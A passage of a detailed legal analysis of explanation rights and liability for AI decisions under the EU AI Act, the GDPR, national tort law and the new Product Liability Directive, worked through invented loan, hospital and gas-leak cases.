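The Digital Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the notices and impact assessments. It did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and gives people the right to an explanation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a copy from before the amendment, gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. A&O Shearman describes that date as the start for all remaining provisions that legislators had not postponed, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* links the later dates to Sections 1 to 3. On this reading, people have had the right to an explanation since August 2026.

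However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes the systems listed in Annex III high-risk, is in Section 1 and does not apply until 2 December 2027. One can argue that Article 86 applies before then because it refers to the Annex III list directly and does not need Article 6. The legislators also rewrote the timetable in detail and could easily have postponed Article 86.

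The view that Article 86 does not apply until Article 6 does is more convincing. If Annex III applied without Article 6, so would Article 86, but the exceptions in Article 6(3) would not. Deployers would then have to explain decisions involving harmless systems until December 2027 and could stop just when the high-risk rules began. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the postponed provisions as those defining the legal framework for high-risk systems. This general description fits that view but is not a ruling on Article 86. Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have settled the question.

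The exemption for older systems in Article 111(2) probably makes the dispute irrelevant for systems already in use. It frees operators, including deployers, from the whole Regulation except its bans on certain practices. It covers every scoring system that a bank is using in December 2026, unless the design later changes significantly. Recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus confirms that such systems may stay on the market without "any additional obligations". Someone refused a loan today is therefore unlikely to get an explanation under Article 86.

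### What data protection law already provides

The GDPR already applies and has no exemption for old systems. If an organisation uses personal data to make one of the solely automated decisions that Article 22 restricts, it must tell the person and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Articles 13 and 14 require this without a request, and Article 15(1)(h) requires it on request. The organisation normally has one month to answer a request and may not charge for it.

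The word "solely" seemed to exclude most loans until the Court of Justice decided *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a customer's credit score, and the bank refused the customer a loan. The customer asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

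The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the customer would be left without an explanation, because the agency would not owe one and the lender would not have the information. According to AlgoSoc, the ruling extends the GDPR's protection to some partly automated decisions in which the automated part plays a determining role.

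In the invented case, the bank runs the software itself, so there is no second company and no such gap. But the reasoning should still apply if the score largely determines the result. A bank will struggle to deny that it does if its officers spend 30 seconds on each file and override 1% of flags. If the officers spend ten minutes on each file and often override the software, the decision is probably not automated, and the applicant may lose the right to an explanation under the GDPR.

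In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court set out what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her to what extent different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a mathematical formula would not.

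The bank could therefore tell its applicant that the software would not have flagged them if their credit history were 24 months long instead of 14. If their history is actually 30 months long, they can see the mistake and have the data corrected. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests.

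Such an explanation is less useful to someone whom the software misjudged on correct data. For example, a bank might refuse a loan to an applicant who has a short credit history but would have repaid it. The bank can explain the refusal accurately even though the refusal was wrong. The GDPR lets the applicant contest the decision and ask a person to review it, but Article 86 does not.

### What Article 86 adds

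Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. The words "to the extent" allow it to apply alongside the GDPR's right to an explanation. If the GDPR entitles the applicant to know how the bank calculated the score, Article 86 can still require the bank to explain how its officer used the score. BEUC therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that Article 86 never applies where the GDPR right does.

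Article 86 is mainly useful, though, for decisions that a person really makes with the software's help. AlgoSoc gives the example of fraud detection, where an algorithm picks out suspects and officials investigate them. The GDPR's right usually does not cover this, but Article 86 can if the system is on the list. It can also cover decisions that do not involve personal data, such as when an employer's software assigns shifts using only aggregated figures. The deployer must also answer without the affected person having to sue. AlgoSoc thinks it may sometimes be easier to ask a national court for the technical documentation, logs and instructions, but few people would go to court to find out why they were refused a small loan.

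Article 86 may add very little for consumer loans. Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data, even if a person takes the final decision. Consumers can ask the lender for an explanation, state their view and request a review of the decision. Refused borrowers fit Article 86 best, but rejected job applicants and students stand to gain more from it because they have no comparable directive.

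### The patient and the passer-by

Article 86 does not cover the hospital's diagnostic software unless the software also falls under Annex III. That list includes systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. If a public hospital used the software's result to decide who could have further treatment, the patient could argue that the hospital was using a listed system. BEUC's example of harm to health is a medical examination scheduled too late because of a calculation error. But a radiologist who reads a scan and finds nothing is making a diagnosis, so a court would probably hold that ordinary diagnostic software is not on the list.

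The GDPR gives the patient more. They can ask the hospital for a copy of their personal data, which should include the scan and the software's result if the hospital still has it. They could also rely on *SCHUFA* to argue that the radiologist drew so strongly on the software that its output was the real decision. That would extend a ruling on credit scores to medicine, and the argument fails if the radiologist examined the scan independently.

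Neither Article 86 nor the GDPR's right to an explanation applies to the passer-by, because no one made a decision about them and the gas company's software processed pressure readings rather than personal data. The passer-by can complain under Article 85, but needs grounds to suspect an infringement, and the evidence is in logs that only the gas company or the provider can read. The market surveillance authority may already have the provider's incident report and can demand the logs, but it does not have to show the passer-by either.

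## Whether a breach of the duties gives an injured person a claim

The AI Act sets fines for breaches of its duties but gives nobody a right to compensation. Article 82 of the GDPR creates such a right, so the legislators knew how to write one. Lawyers disagree about whether a breach of Article 13, 14 or 26 of the AI Act can still support a claim under national law.

### What the Act leaves to other law

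Two recitals deal with compensation. Under recital 9, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, EU-law remedies for people harmed by AI, including compensation for defective products, "remain unaffected and fully applicable". According to the European Commission's *Recital 170*, EU and national law "already provide effective remedies". A provider can cite that sentence to argue that the legislators saw no need for a new claim. An injured person can reply that the legislators assumed remedies existed, so courts should fill the gap where national law offers no remedy.

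Two articles on testing expressly preserve liability for damage. Under Article 57(12), companies in a regulatory sandbox, a test scheme supervised by an authority, remain liable under EU and national law for damage their experiments cause to third parties. If they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, they avoid administrative fines but remain liable for damage. Article 60(9) makes providers liable under the same laws for damage from tests in real-world conditions. Neither article creates a separate claim, so someone injured in a test must still meet the conditions of ordinary liability law.

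### The protective-norm argument

German law offers the clearest way to turn a breach of public law into a private claim. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025) gives section 823 of the German Civil Code in English. Under subsection 1, anyone who negligently harms another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right must pay for the loss. This does not cover purely financial loss. Subsection 2 imposes the same obligation on anyone who infringes a statute "intended to protect another person", known as a protective norm, and can cover purely financial loss.

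For Articles 13, 14 and 26, the argument has three premises:

1. The article aims to protect individuals, and not only the public or the market.
2. The claimant belongs to the group it protects.
3. The claimant suffered the kind of harm it aims to prevent.

If all three hold, a company that negligently breached the article and thereby caused the harm owes compensation.

The first premise is easiest to defend for Article 14, because its second paragraph aims oversight at risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and only individuals can suffer harm to their health. Article 1, in Osborne Clarke's copy, lists the same interests alongside the internal market and innovation, but a rule can protect individuals and serve those wider aims too. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) also supports the premise, since it describes the Act as built on Europe's product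 safety regime, and German lawyers generally regard product safety rules as protective norms. The premise is harder to defend for Article 13 because its text mentions only what deployers need.

The patient and the passer-by also satisfy the second and third premises under Article 14, because both suffered physical injury. The loan applicant has to point to a fundamental right, which is harder after a random error than after discrimination.

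The argument therefore works best for the patient and the passer-by, who need it least. They can already sue under subsection 1 for negligent injury, so a protective norm mainly makes carelessness easier for them to prove. The applicant has no claim under subsection 1 and depends on subsection 2.

### Grapes, breast implants and diesel cars

EU law can require national courts to allow a private claim even where national law would not. Three rulings of the Court of Justice show when it does.

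In *Muñoz* (C-253/00, *Judgment of the Court*, 2002), a Spanish grape grower and its parent company had complained several times to the British inspectorate that importers were selling their variety, "Superior Seedless", under other names. The inspectorate did nothing, so the companies sued. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that traders must be able to enforce the EU's labelling rules against competitors in civil proceedings. It reasoned that private actions supplement official checks and discourage practices that are often difficult to detect.

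Like the regulation in *Muñoz*, the AI Act is directly applicable, and an authority will find it at least as hard to discover that a bank gives its credit officers 30 seconds per file as to discover the breach in that case. But the growers in *Muñoz* wanted a court order to stop the sales, not damages, and they were competitors in a market that the rules were meant to keep fair. The case supports private enforcement in general but does not establish that a refused borrower is the right person to enforce the Act.

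*Schmitt* is closer to the hospital case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) describes a patient who had her breast implants removed after French authorities found that the manufacturer had used industrial silicone. Because the manufacturer was insolvent, she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, which had audited its quality system. The Court agreed that the auditor's role was to protect patients, but it left the conditions of liability to national law, provided that claims based on EU law fare no worse than similar domestic claims and that national rules do not make them practically impossible.

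After *Schmitt*, an EU safety rule can satisfy the first premise without obliging a country to grant damages, but the ruling doesn't prevent a country from granting them. In 2020 the German Federal Court of Justice held in another implant case that the auditor's duties were protective norms.

The third ruling helps claimants most. *Mercedes-Benz* (C-100/21) concerned a driver whose diesel car had software that reduced exhaust cleaning in cold weather. The driver was uninjured but claimed a financial loss, which German courts had refused to compensate for mere negligence. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-100/21* (2023) that the certificate of conformity a manufacturer must give the buyer creates a direct link between the two. The rules therefore protect the buyer's own interests, and member states must provide a right to compensation.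 National law can still limit the amount as long as compensation remains adequate, as Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union interprets right to compensation* reported of the *Volkswagen* ruling in August 2025.

The loan applicant receives no certificate, and the provider's instructions go to the bank, so it is hard to find a direct link between the provider and the applicant. The bank, however, must notify the applicant under Article 26(11) and may owe an explanation of its decision. *Mercedes-Benz* therefore supports a claim against the bank better than one against the provider. It doesn't help the passer-by, because neither company has to tell them anything.

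### The German dispute over Article 13

The same question arises for duties outside Articles 13, 14 and 26. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which discusses the draft Act, predicted that a provider's liability in some member states would depend largely on whether Article 9 protects individuals. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* (2025) applies section 823(2) to the Act's copyright duties.

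Sierek's *Private Enforcement als Innovationshemmnis* discusses Article 13 in the most detail. He reconciles the three rulings by asking whether EU law would be ineffective without a private claim. It usually would be if authorities can hardly detect breaches, or if a rule creates duties between private parties. He thinks one or both conditions hold for many of the Act's duties, including Articles 13 and 14 and most of Article 26.

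But EU law requires only a balanced minimum of effectiveness, so it may be enough if somebody can sue. For Article 13, Sierek suggests the deployer. He reads the transparency duty as a term of the licence contract between the provider and the deployer. A bank that deployed a system and received misleading instructions could then claim damages from the provider for breach of contract.

Most of the German authors Sierek cites would also let third parties sue, because they regard Article 13 as a protective norm. Sierek disagrees because he finds nothing in the text to suggest that the legislators wanted providers to compensate third parties for financial losses, and recital 72 stresses the duty towards deployers. He also argues that providers would owe money to an unmanageable number of people for losses they could hardly estimate beforehand. He believes that claims by deployers will enforce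 the article well enough, since deployers regularly lose money themselves when a provider breaches it.

That last step fails in the credit case. The bank never learns which refused applicants would have repaid, so it has no measurable loss from the 9,500 good borrowers its system flags and no reason to sue the supplier over them. Those borrowers do suffer a loss, but they cannot sue. Sierek's worry about the number of claimants is more persuasive, although a provider that tests its software properly will know roughly how many good borrowers it flags. German courts have long avoided general liability for negligently caused financial loss, and they may well side with him on Article 13.

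Articles 14 and 26 offer a stronger basis for a claim. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, an expert opinion on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry, examines the same question under Austrian law, which also recognises protective norms. It distinguishes deployer duties that serve a fair procedure and a correct decision, such as assigning competent overseers, from those that help affected people check and challenge a decision, such as keeping logs and notifying people.

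The opinion also draws on the withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which singled out certain duties of providers and deployers. From this it infers that the duties to follow the instructions and to use suitable input data are protective norms, and that Articles 13 and 14 may be too. But a withdrawn proposal is weak evidence of what the legislators intended in the AI Act. The purpose clause in Article 14(2) is a better reason to treat Article 14 as a protective norm.

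Courts can't settle the matter soon, because nobody can breach these duties before they apply.

### Carelessness under German and French law

An injured person can also use the Act without arguing that any of its articles is a protective norm. In Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), Cristina Frattone points out that courts can use the Act's duties and the related standards as a benchmark for what a careful company does. If the provider instructs the hospital to have a second radiologist read certain scans, and the hospital skips this to save money, it will struggle to convince a court that it was careful. Compliance is good evidence of care, but courts can demand more than the regulatory minimum.

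French law makes this simpler. Under Article 1240 of the French Civil Code, anyone whose fault causes damage to another must repair it. The article does not list protected rights, a breach of a statutory duty normally counts as a fault, and financial loss is recoverable. A refused borrower in Lyon therefore does not have to show that the duty is a protective norm, the point debated in German law, but must still prove damage and causation.

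Fault depends partly on what the provider disclosed. If the instructions warn that the software performs badly on an old type of scanner, and the hospital uses it on that scanner anyway, the fault is mainly the hospital's. If the provider knew of the weakness and left it out of the instructions, the hospital could reasonably rely on the output, and the provider is the better defendant.

However, a warning should not always shift responsibility, because Article 9 puts safer design before information. A provider that could have fixed the problem with the old scanners has not done its duty by mentioning it deep in the instructions. A vague warning such as "accuracy may vary" also gives a hospital little to act on.

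An injured person has no fault-based claim if everyone was careful. For example, if the software misses a tumour within its stated error rate, and a rested, well-trained radiologist checks the scan properly and also misses it, the patient has no such claim against the hospital or the provider.

The passer-by is better off, at least against the gas company. Under section 2 of Germany's Liability Act (*Haftpflichtgesetz*), the operator of a gas pipeline must compensate people injured by escaping gas, up to a statutory limit and with few exceptions, even if the operator was not careless. French law similarly holds whoever controls a dangerous object liable for the harm it causes. The AI Act gives the passer-by almost no information, but under these rules they may never need to find out that a model misread a sensor.

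### What a better overseer would have done

Proving that a breach caused the harm is often harder than proving the breach itself. A defendant may argue that the harm came from the radiologist's decision rather than the software. This argument is usually weak, because another person's foreseeable mistake does not normally relieve the first wrongdoer of liability. Article 14 expressly mentions automation bias, so a provider would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a radiologist relying too heavily on its software.

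Showing what would have happened without the breach is harder. If the hospital breached Article 26 by giving its radiologists too little time, more time would not have changed the software's output. The patient therefore has to show that a radiologist with enough time would have noticed the tumour despite that output.

Suppose hurried radiologists find 20 of every 100 tumours that the software misses, and unhurried ones find those 20 and 20 more. Hurried review leaves 80 patients undiagnosed, and proper review would have helped 20 of them. Each of the 80 can prove a breach, but the chance that it harmed any particular patient is only 25%.

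A German court has to be convinced that the breach caused the injury, so a 25% chance that it did is far too low. The patient would need a rule that reverses the burden of proof. German medical law has one for gross treatment errors, but not every shortage of time would count as one. French courts can compensate a lost chance in proportion to its size. If an earlier diagnosis would certainly have avoided €100,000 of harm, the patient could receive €25,000 in France and nothing in Germany.

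The patient would also need to know how often hurried and unhurried radiologists catch the software's mistakes, but perhaps nobody has measured this. According to Verfassungsblog, such gaps in information can discourage people from suing and lead to settlements that hide who was responsible.

### Whether overseers absorb the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. In her account, the operator protects the system and the companies behind it by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

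The Act's duties could produce more such cases. After a missed tumour, the file will contain instructions that warned of automation bias, a certificate of the radiologist's training and a log of when the radiologist clicked "accept". These records make the radiologist look careless. Wilson and colleagues similarly worry that vague talk of a "human in the loop" lets organisations avoid accountability.

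The best reply to Elish's account is that the organisation usually pays in civil law. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors did not charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The criminal outcome fits Elish's account, but Uber reached a settlement with members of the victim's family.

French employers are liable for the faults their employees commit at work. German companies are liable to their contractual partners for their staff's mistakes as if those mistakes were their own. Without a contract, a German employer can escape liability for an employee's wrong by proving that it selected and supervised the employee carefully. A hospital that breached Article 26 by assigning an untrained overseer would find that hard to prove.

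Negligence also requires that the person could have done better. A credit officer with only 30 seconds per file has a good defence, which is also evidence against the bank. But overseers should not be freed from all responsibility, because a radiologist with enough time and authority should be held responsible for not looking.

Elish's argument is therefore stronger for criminal charges, disciplinary action and damage to reputation than for compensation. But it also applies to companies, because a provider can write instructions that leave every difficult case to the deployer's judgement, then cite those instructions when something goes wrong.

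### The refused loan

The applicant's best claim is against the bank, under contract law. By applying for a loan, the applicant enters a pre-contractual relationship in which the bank owes them a duty of care. According to the Sozialministerium opinion, a bank that breaks the rules on credit assessment also breaches this duty. Austrian law presumes that the bank was at fault and holds it liable for the mistakes of a credit agency it uses. Under this claim, the applicant can recover pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or property damage. German law leads to much the same result.

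The first remedy is a new, correct assessment. The applicant can go further only if a correct assessment would have led to a different result. They can then demand the loan or better terms, or money if the loan has become useless to them. Suppose the bank would have lent €20,000 over five years at 6%, and the applicant borrowed elsewhere at 10%. The monthly payment rises from about €387 to €425, so the refusal costs the applicant roughly €2,300.

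The applicant normally has to prove that the bank would have granted the loan. The opinion argues for reversing this burden once the applicant has proved certain breaches. If the bank left the review to staff who were neither allowed nor trained to question the score, it would have to show that a proper review would also have ended in refusal. This is sensible because only the bank knows how it decides, but the opinion presents the reversal as well arguable, not as settled law.

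Most applicants will not be able to prove a lasting financial loss. The opinion considers the humiliation of a wrong score the more typical harm, but Austrian contract law does not reliably compensate it. The opinion recommends that Austria change this in the legislation accompanying the AI Act. Such harm is also hard to value in money, and *Developing a harm-based approach* (2026) includes that difficulty in its account of what tort law can achieve for victims of AI.

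Article 82 of the GDPR covers both financial and non-material damage, but it requires a breach of the GDPR, and a wrong prediction is not automatically a breach. If the bank confused the applicant with someone else, it processed inaccurate data. If it used correct data and misjudged a person with a short credit history, the applicant has to find another breach, such as a solely automated refusal with no chance of human review. According to the opinion, Austrian credit law probably permits automated credit decisions as such, so the claim would depend on missing safeguards.

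The Court of Justice's rulings make it easier to bring these claims than to recover much money from them. Worry or annoyance can count as damage, but a breach alone is not enough, and the claimant must prove that they felt the worry or annoyance and suffered its consequences. Compensation is meant to make good the loss, not to deter, so the seriousness of the defendant's fault does not increase the amount. An apology can sometimes be sufficient compensation. In a case about leaked Facebook data, the German Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that €100 might be appropriate for the mere loss of control over data.

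Discrimination law makes proof easier for the applicant. Under section 38 of Austria's Equal Treatment Act, the applicant only has to make a credible case of discrimination. The bank must then prove that another motive was more likely to have been decisive, or that the difference in treatment was justified. Compensation includes non-material harm. If the system flags 30% of creditworthy recent immigrants but 9% of other creditworthy borrowers, those figures could support a claim of indirect discrimination by ethnic origin.

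The applicant would first have to obtain the figures, perhaps through an equality body. The bank would probably reply that a short credit history is a legitimate criterion. According to the opinion, it is also doubtful whether the Austrian rules cover mortgages, because those rules apply only to services available to the general public.

The applicant is unlikely to succeed in a claim against the software supplier. They have no contract with it and suffered no injury, and manufacturers' strict liability does not cover purely financial loss. In Germany and Austria, their only remaining argument is that the supplier breached a protective norm, which is contested.

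### Collective actions

Few people will sue a bank over €2,300, and even fewer over €100. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the list of laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions under Directive (EU) 2020/1828. These organisations can ask a court to stop an infringement or order redress, such as compensation.

An order to stop is the more promising of the two because the organisation does not have to prove that individual consumers suffered a loss or that the company was at fault. Once the duties apply, the organisation could ask a court to prohibit a bank from using scoring software without competent overseers.

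The directive provides a procedure for seeking compensation but no new claim, so a redress action faces every problem that an individual claim does. Suppose proper oversight would have caught the errors for 40% of the 9,500 wrongly flagged borrowers, while the bank's hurried review caught none. Then 3,800 people lost a loan because of the breach. At €2,300 each, their losses come to about €8.7 million, but nobody can tell which 3,800 they are. A court that accepted statistical proof could divide the sum among all 9,500. German law makes this difficult because it requires the consumers' claims in a redress action to be essentially similar, and the bank will argue that each application was different.

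The directive also protects only consumers. A rejected job applicant may not count as one, although recruitment software is among the Act's main high-risk uses.

### False statements by chatbots

A chatbot can also harm people by producing falsehoods about them. The high-risk duties do not apply, because answering general questions is not a use listed in Annex III. Claimants have instead relied on ordinary laws protecting reputation, so far with some success.

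In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI because its chatbot, Grok, had falsely stated that Campact, a German campaign group, received its funding from taxpayers. The Kiel Regional Court had ruled similarly in 2024 against a business information website whose software wrongly announced that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The court held that automation did not excuse the operator.

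Both claimants were organisations, and German law protects an organisation's reputation much as it does a person's. In 2025, a Norwegian man instead complained to the data protection authority that ChatGPT had said he murdered his children.

Such claimants have an easier case than the refused borrower. They can show the court the false statement itself, and the output harms them without a credit officer's decision in between. A German court can also prohibit the statement's repetition even if the claimant proves neither negligence nor financial loss.

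## Product liability for people injured by defective AI

A patient injured by defective software can sue the company that made it under product liability law. Unlike a negligence claim against the hospital, this claim does not require proof that somebody was careless. The patient has to prove an injury, a defect in the software and a causal link between the two. Europe has had common rules of this kind since 1985. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces them for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

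The directive lists software as a product, whereas its status was disputed under the old rules. According to recital 13, this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

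Any natural person who suffers damage can claim compensation, including a passer-by who never bought or used the product. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, but an insurer that has compensated a victim may take over the victim's claim.

### Who is liable

Under Article 8, the manufacturer is liable, along with anyone who sells the product under their own name and the maker of any defective component. If a language model inside the diagnostic software causes the defect, the patient can sue both the software company and the model's supplier. The supplier is not liable if it proves that the defect came from how the software company designed its product.

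If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, they can sue the company that warehouses and ships the product. A distributor is liable only if no such company in the EU can be identified and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

Ordinary deployers are not among the parties liable under the directive. A hospital that buys diagnostic software and uses it badly may still owe compensation for its own fault under national law.

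A hospital that develops its own tumour detector, however, counts as a manufacturer, because Article 4(10) covers anyone who develops a product for their own use. Recital 26 extends commercial activity to products made for publicly funded services. Under Article 4(10), first use in the course of business is enough, even if the product is never marketed. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, overlooks this when he assumes that the tools he builds and uses only himself fall outside the rules because he never markets them. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then markets it or puts it into service also becomes its manufacturer.

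### What the injured person can recover

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to mental health. It also covers damage to property other than the defective product, and loss of data that the person did not use professionally. Compensation includes resulting losses such as medical bills and lost income. National law determines how much is due for pain and suffering, but national law may not cap the manufacturer's liability.

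The refused loan applicant cannot recover the €2,300 that a wrong refusal may cost under the directive, because recital 24 says that pure economic loss, discrimination and invasions of privacy do not by themselves trigger liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that act on a customer's behalf. A company that sells such an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.

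The words "by themselves" leave room for some claims where discrimination leads to a kind of damage the directive lists. If diagnostic software misses more cancers in people with dark skin, the directive compensates a patient whose missed cancer spread, though not for the discrimination itself. A credit applicant who developed medically recognised depression after a wrong refusal has also suffered a listed kind of damage, but would struggle to show that the software lacks the *safety* people may expect of it.

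The directive does not cover damage to property used only for work. Wagner (2026) calls this absurd in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, an expert statement to the German parliament. If a defective product causes a road accident, the owner of a damaged delivery van cannot claim under these rules, although the owner of a private car could. The van's owner has to rely on ordinary negligence law. Wagner would like Germany to close the gap but doubts that it is allowed to, because the directive forbids member states from going further than it does.

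### Wrong output as "information"

A manufacturer might argue that its software works properly and only produced a false statement. The argument comes from *Krone* (C-65/20), a 2021 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the properties of the printed paper.

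Recital 13 of the new directive keeps this position by stating that information is not a product. Wagner concludes that a chatbot's manufacturer is not liable under product liability law for grossly wrong medical advice, even if someone's health suffers. He concedes that the Court's reasoning is weaker now that the new directive covers some digital services. But he thinks the result is right, because a test for defects is poorly suited to weighing free expression against the protection of individuals.

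His argument should not extend to the hospital's software. The newspaper was a sound product that contained a person's mistake. Diagnostic software is meant to produce a result from a scan, so a wrong result can be a failure of the product itself. Recital 13 excludes the *content* of files such as e-books, but describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Recital 17 extends liability to traffic data in a navigation system and to services that track a user's health, both of which supply information. If every output in words or numbers were exempt, the directive would cover little AI other than the kind that controls moving machines.

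General chatbots are harder to classify. A court could follow Wagner for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject and still treat one marketed for diagnosing illness as a medical product. The gas company's controller doesn't raise this problem, because its output opens and closes valves.

### The safety people may expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The expectations are those of the public at large, not of the particular victim. A court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and the safety rules that apply to it. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, the court also considers any failure to do so.

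Most products that meet this standard never hurt anyone, but even a good statistical model will be wrong in some cases, and its manufacturer knows this beforehand. Whether an error shows that the model is defective depends on the kind of error.

#### An error within the expected rate

Suppose the diagnostic software misses the patient's tumour, but it misses only five tumours in 100, as its instructions state, and no comparable product does better.

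The patient can compare the error to a flaw in a single item from a production line, such as one cracked bottle in a crate. As Wagner explains, German courts hold manufacturers liable for such flaws even though no quality control can eliminate them. On this view, if a system misses one tumour in 20, the manufacturer has to pay for that error as a cost of doing business.

Software that misses a tumour is not quite comparable to a cracked bottle, because the bottle differs from its maker's design, whereas every copy of the software would miss the same tumour. The patient's complaint is therefore about the design, and under Article 7(3) a product is not defective solely because a better one exists or comes out later. The better view is therefore that an error is not in itself a defect if the software's error rate is reasonable.

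Software with an acceptable average error rate can still make errors that nobody should have to accept. If one of the five missed tumours is four centimetres wide and any radiologist would have seen it, the patient has a good case, because people may accept that software overlooks a faint shadow but still expect it to find a mass of that size. A patient with dark skin whose tumour was missed also has a good case if the software misses five tumours in 100 overall but 15 in 100 among patients with dark skin.

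#### What a warning can change

A manufacturer cannot make an error rate reasonable by disclosing it. According to recital 31 of the Product Liability Directive, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. If radiologists working alone miss ten tumours in 100 and the software misses 30, the software is probably defective even if its instructions, which the patient never reads, give that figure on page one.

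Yet Article 7 lists instructions among the circumstances for assessing whether a product is defective, so disclosure must be able to make some difference. A sensible test is whether anyone can act on the disclosure. A hospital told not to use the software with a certain old scanner can avoid the danger, but one told that the software misses five tumours in 100 cannot, because it does not know which five.

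Even a usable warning may not protect the manufacturer from liability. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and recital 31 gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A manufacturer that could cheaply make the software reject scans from the old scanner should not rely on busy staff remembering a warning in the manual.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to disclose their system's limitations, but disclosure only partly protects them in a product liability case and gives claimants a figure to test the system against. Not disclosing them would be worse, because it would breach the Act and leave deployers unable to prevent the harm.

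#### An error rate worse than declared

Now suppose the instructions give a rate of five misses in 100, but the software misses 15. This is the clearest case of a defect, because the product is less safe than its manufacturer presented it to be.

The difference must be more than chance would explain. If the true miss rate is 5%, a hospital will still see eight or more misses among 100 tumours about 13% of the time, so eight misses are weak evidence of a higher rate. Fifteen or more would occur by chance only about once in 7,000 such samples. One patient cannot gather these figures, but the hospital or the manufacturer may have them.

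Causation is less obvious, because five of the 15 patients would have gone undiagnosed even if the software had performed as promised. The chance that the excess errors harmed any given one of the 15 is therefore about 67%. If an update caused the problem, an expert can run the previous version on the same scan and see whether it finds the tumour, a test that is impossible with people.

#### A design that defeats oversight

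In another version of the software, the error rate is as declared, but the screen shows a green tick and closes the scan whenever the software finds nothing. A radiologist who wants to look at the scan has to go through several menus to reopen it. The model is no worse than competing models, but the product as a whole is more dangerous because its design encourages radiologists to skip their own check.

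Clinicians rely on a system's output even after a warning, as the experiment with knee scans found, so a manufacturer has to expect overreliance as part of the software's foreseeable use. The design should therefore count as defective if a safer layout was readily available, even though the manufacturer will reply that the radiologist should have looked.

### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Two sets of rules make this easier.

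If a claimant has made the claim plausible and requests disclosure, Article 9 requires the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. That could include the technical documentation under the AI Act, which an injured person otherwise has no right to read. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents from its data, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. Trade secrets are not automatically exempt from disclosure, but the court can restrict who sees them.

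Wagner notes that the right to disclosure under Article 9 applies only during a lawsuit and only against the parties to it. The patient therefore has to sue the software company before seeing its files, and cannot use Article 9 to obtain the logs of a hospital that is not a defendant.

Article 10 adds rebuttable presumptions:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
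| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The last presumption was written with AI in mind. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty and adds that the claimant need not explain how the system works. The claimant still has to show that a defect or a causal link is *likely*.

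The presumption about typical damage may matter more. Suppose the green tick has the same effect as hurried review in the earlier negligence example, so a better screen would have helped 20 of the 80 undiagnosed patients. A 25% chance that the screen caused a patient's harm is far too low for a negligence claim in Germany. But a missed tumour is a typical consequence of a screen that discourages people from looking, so the court may have to presume the causal link in a claim against the manufacturer.

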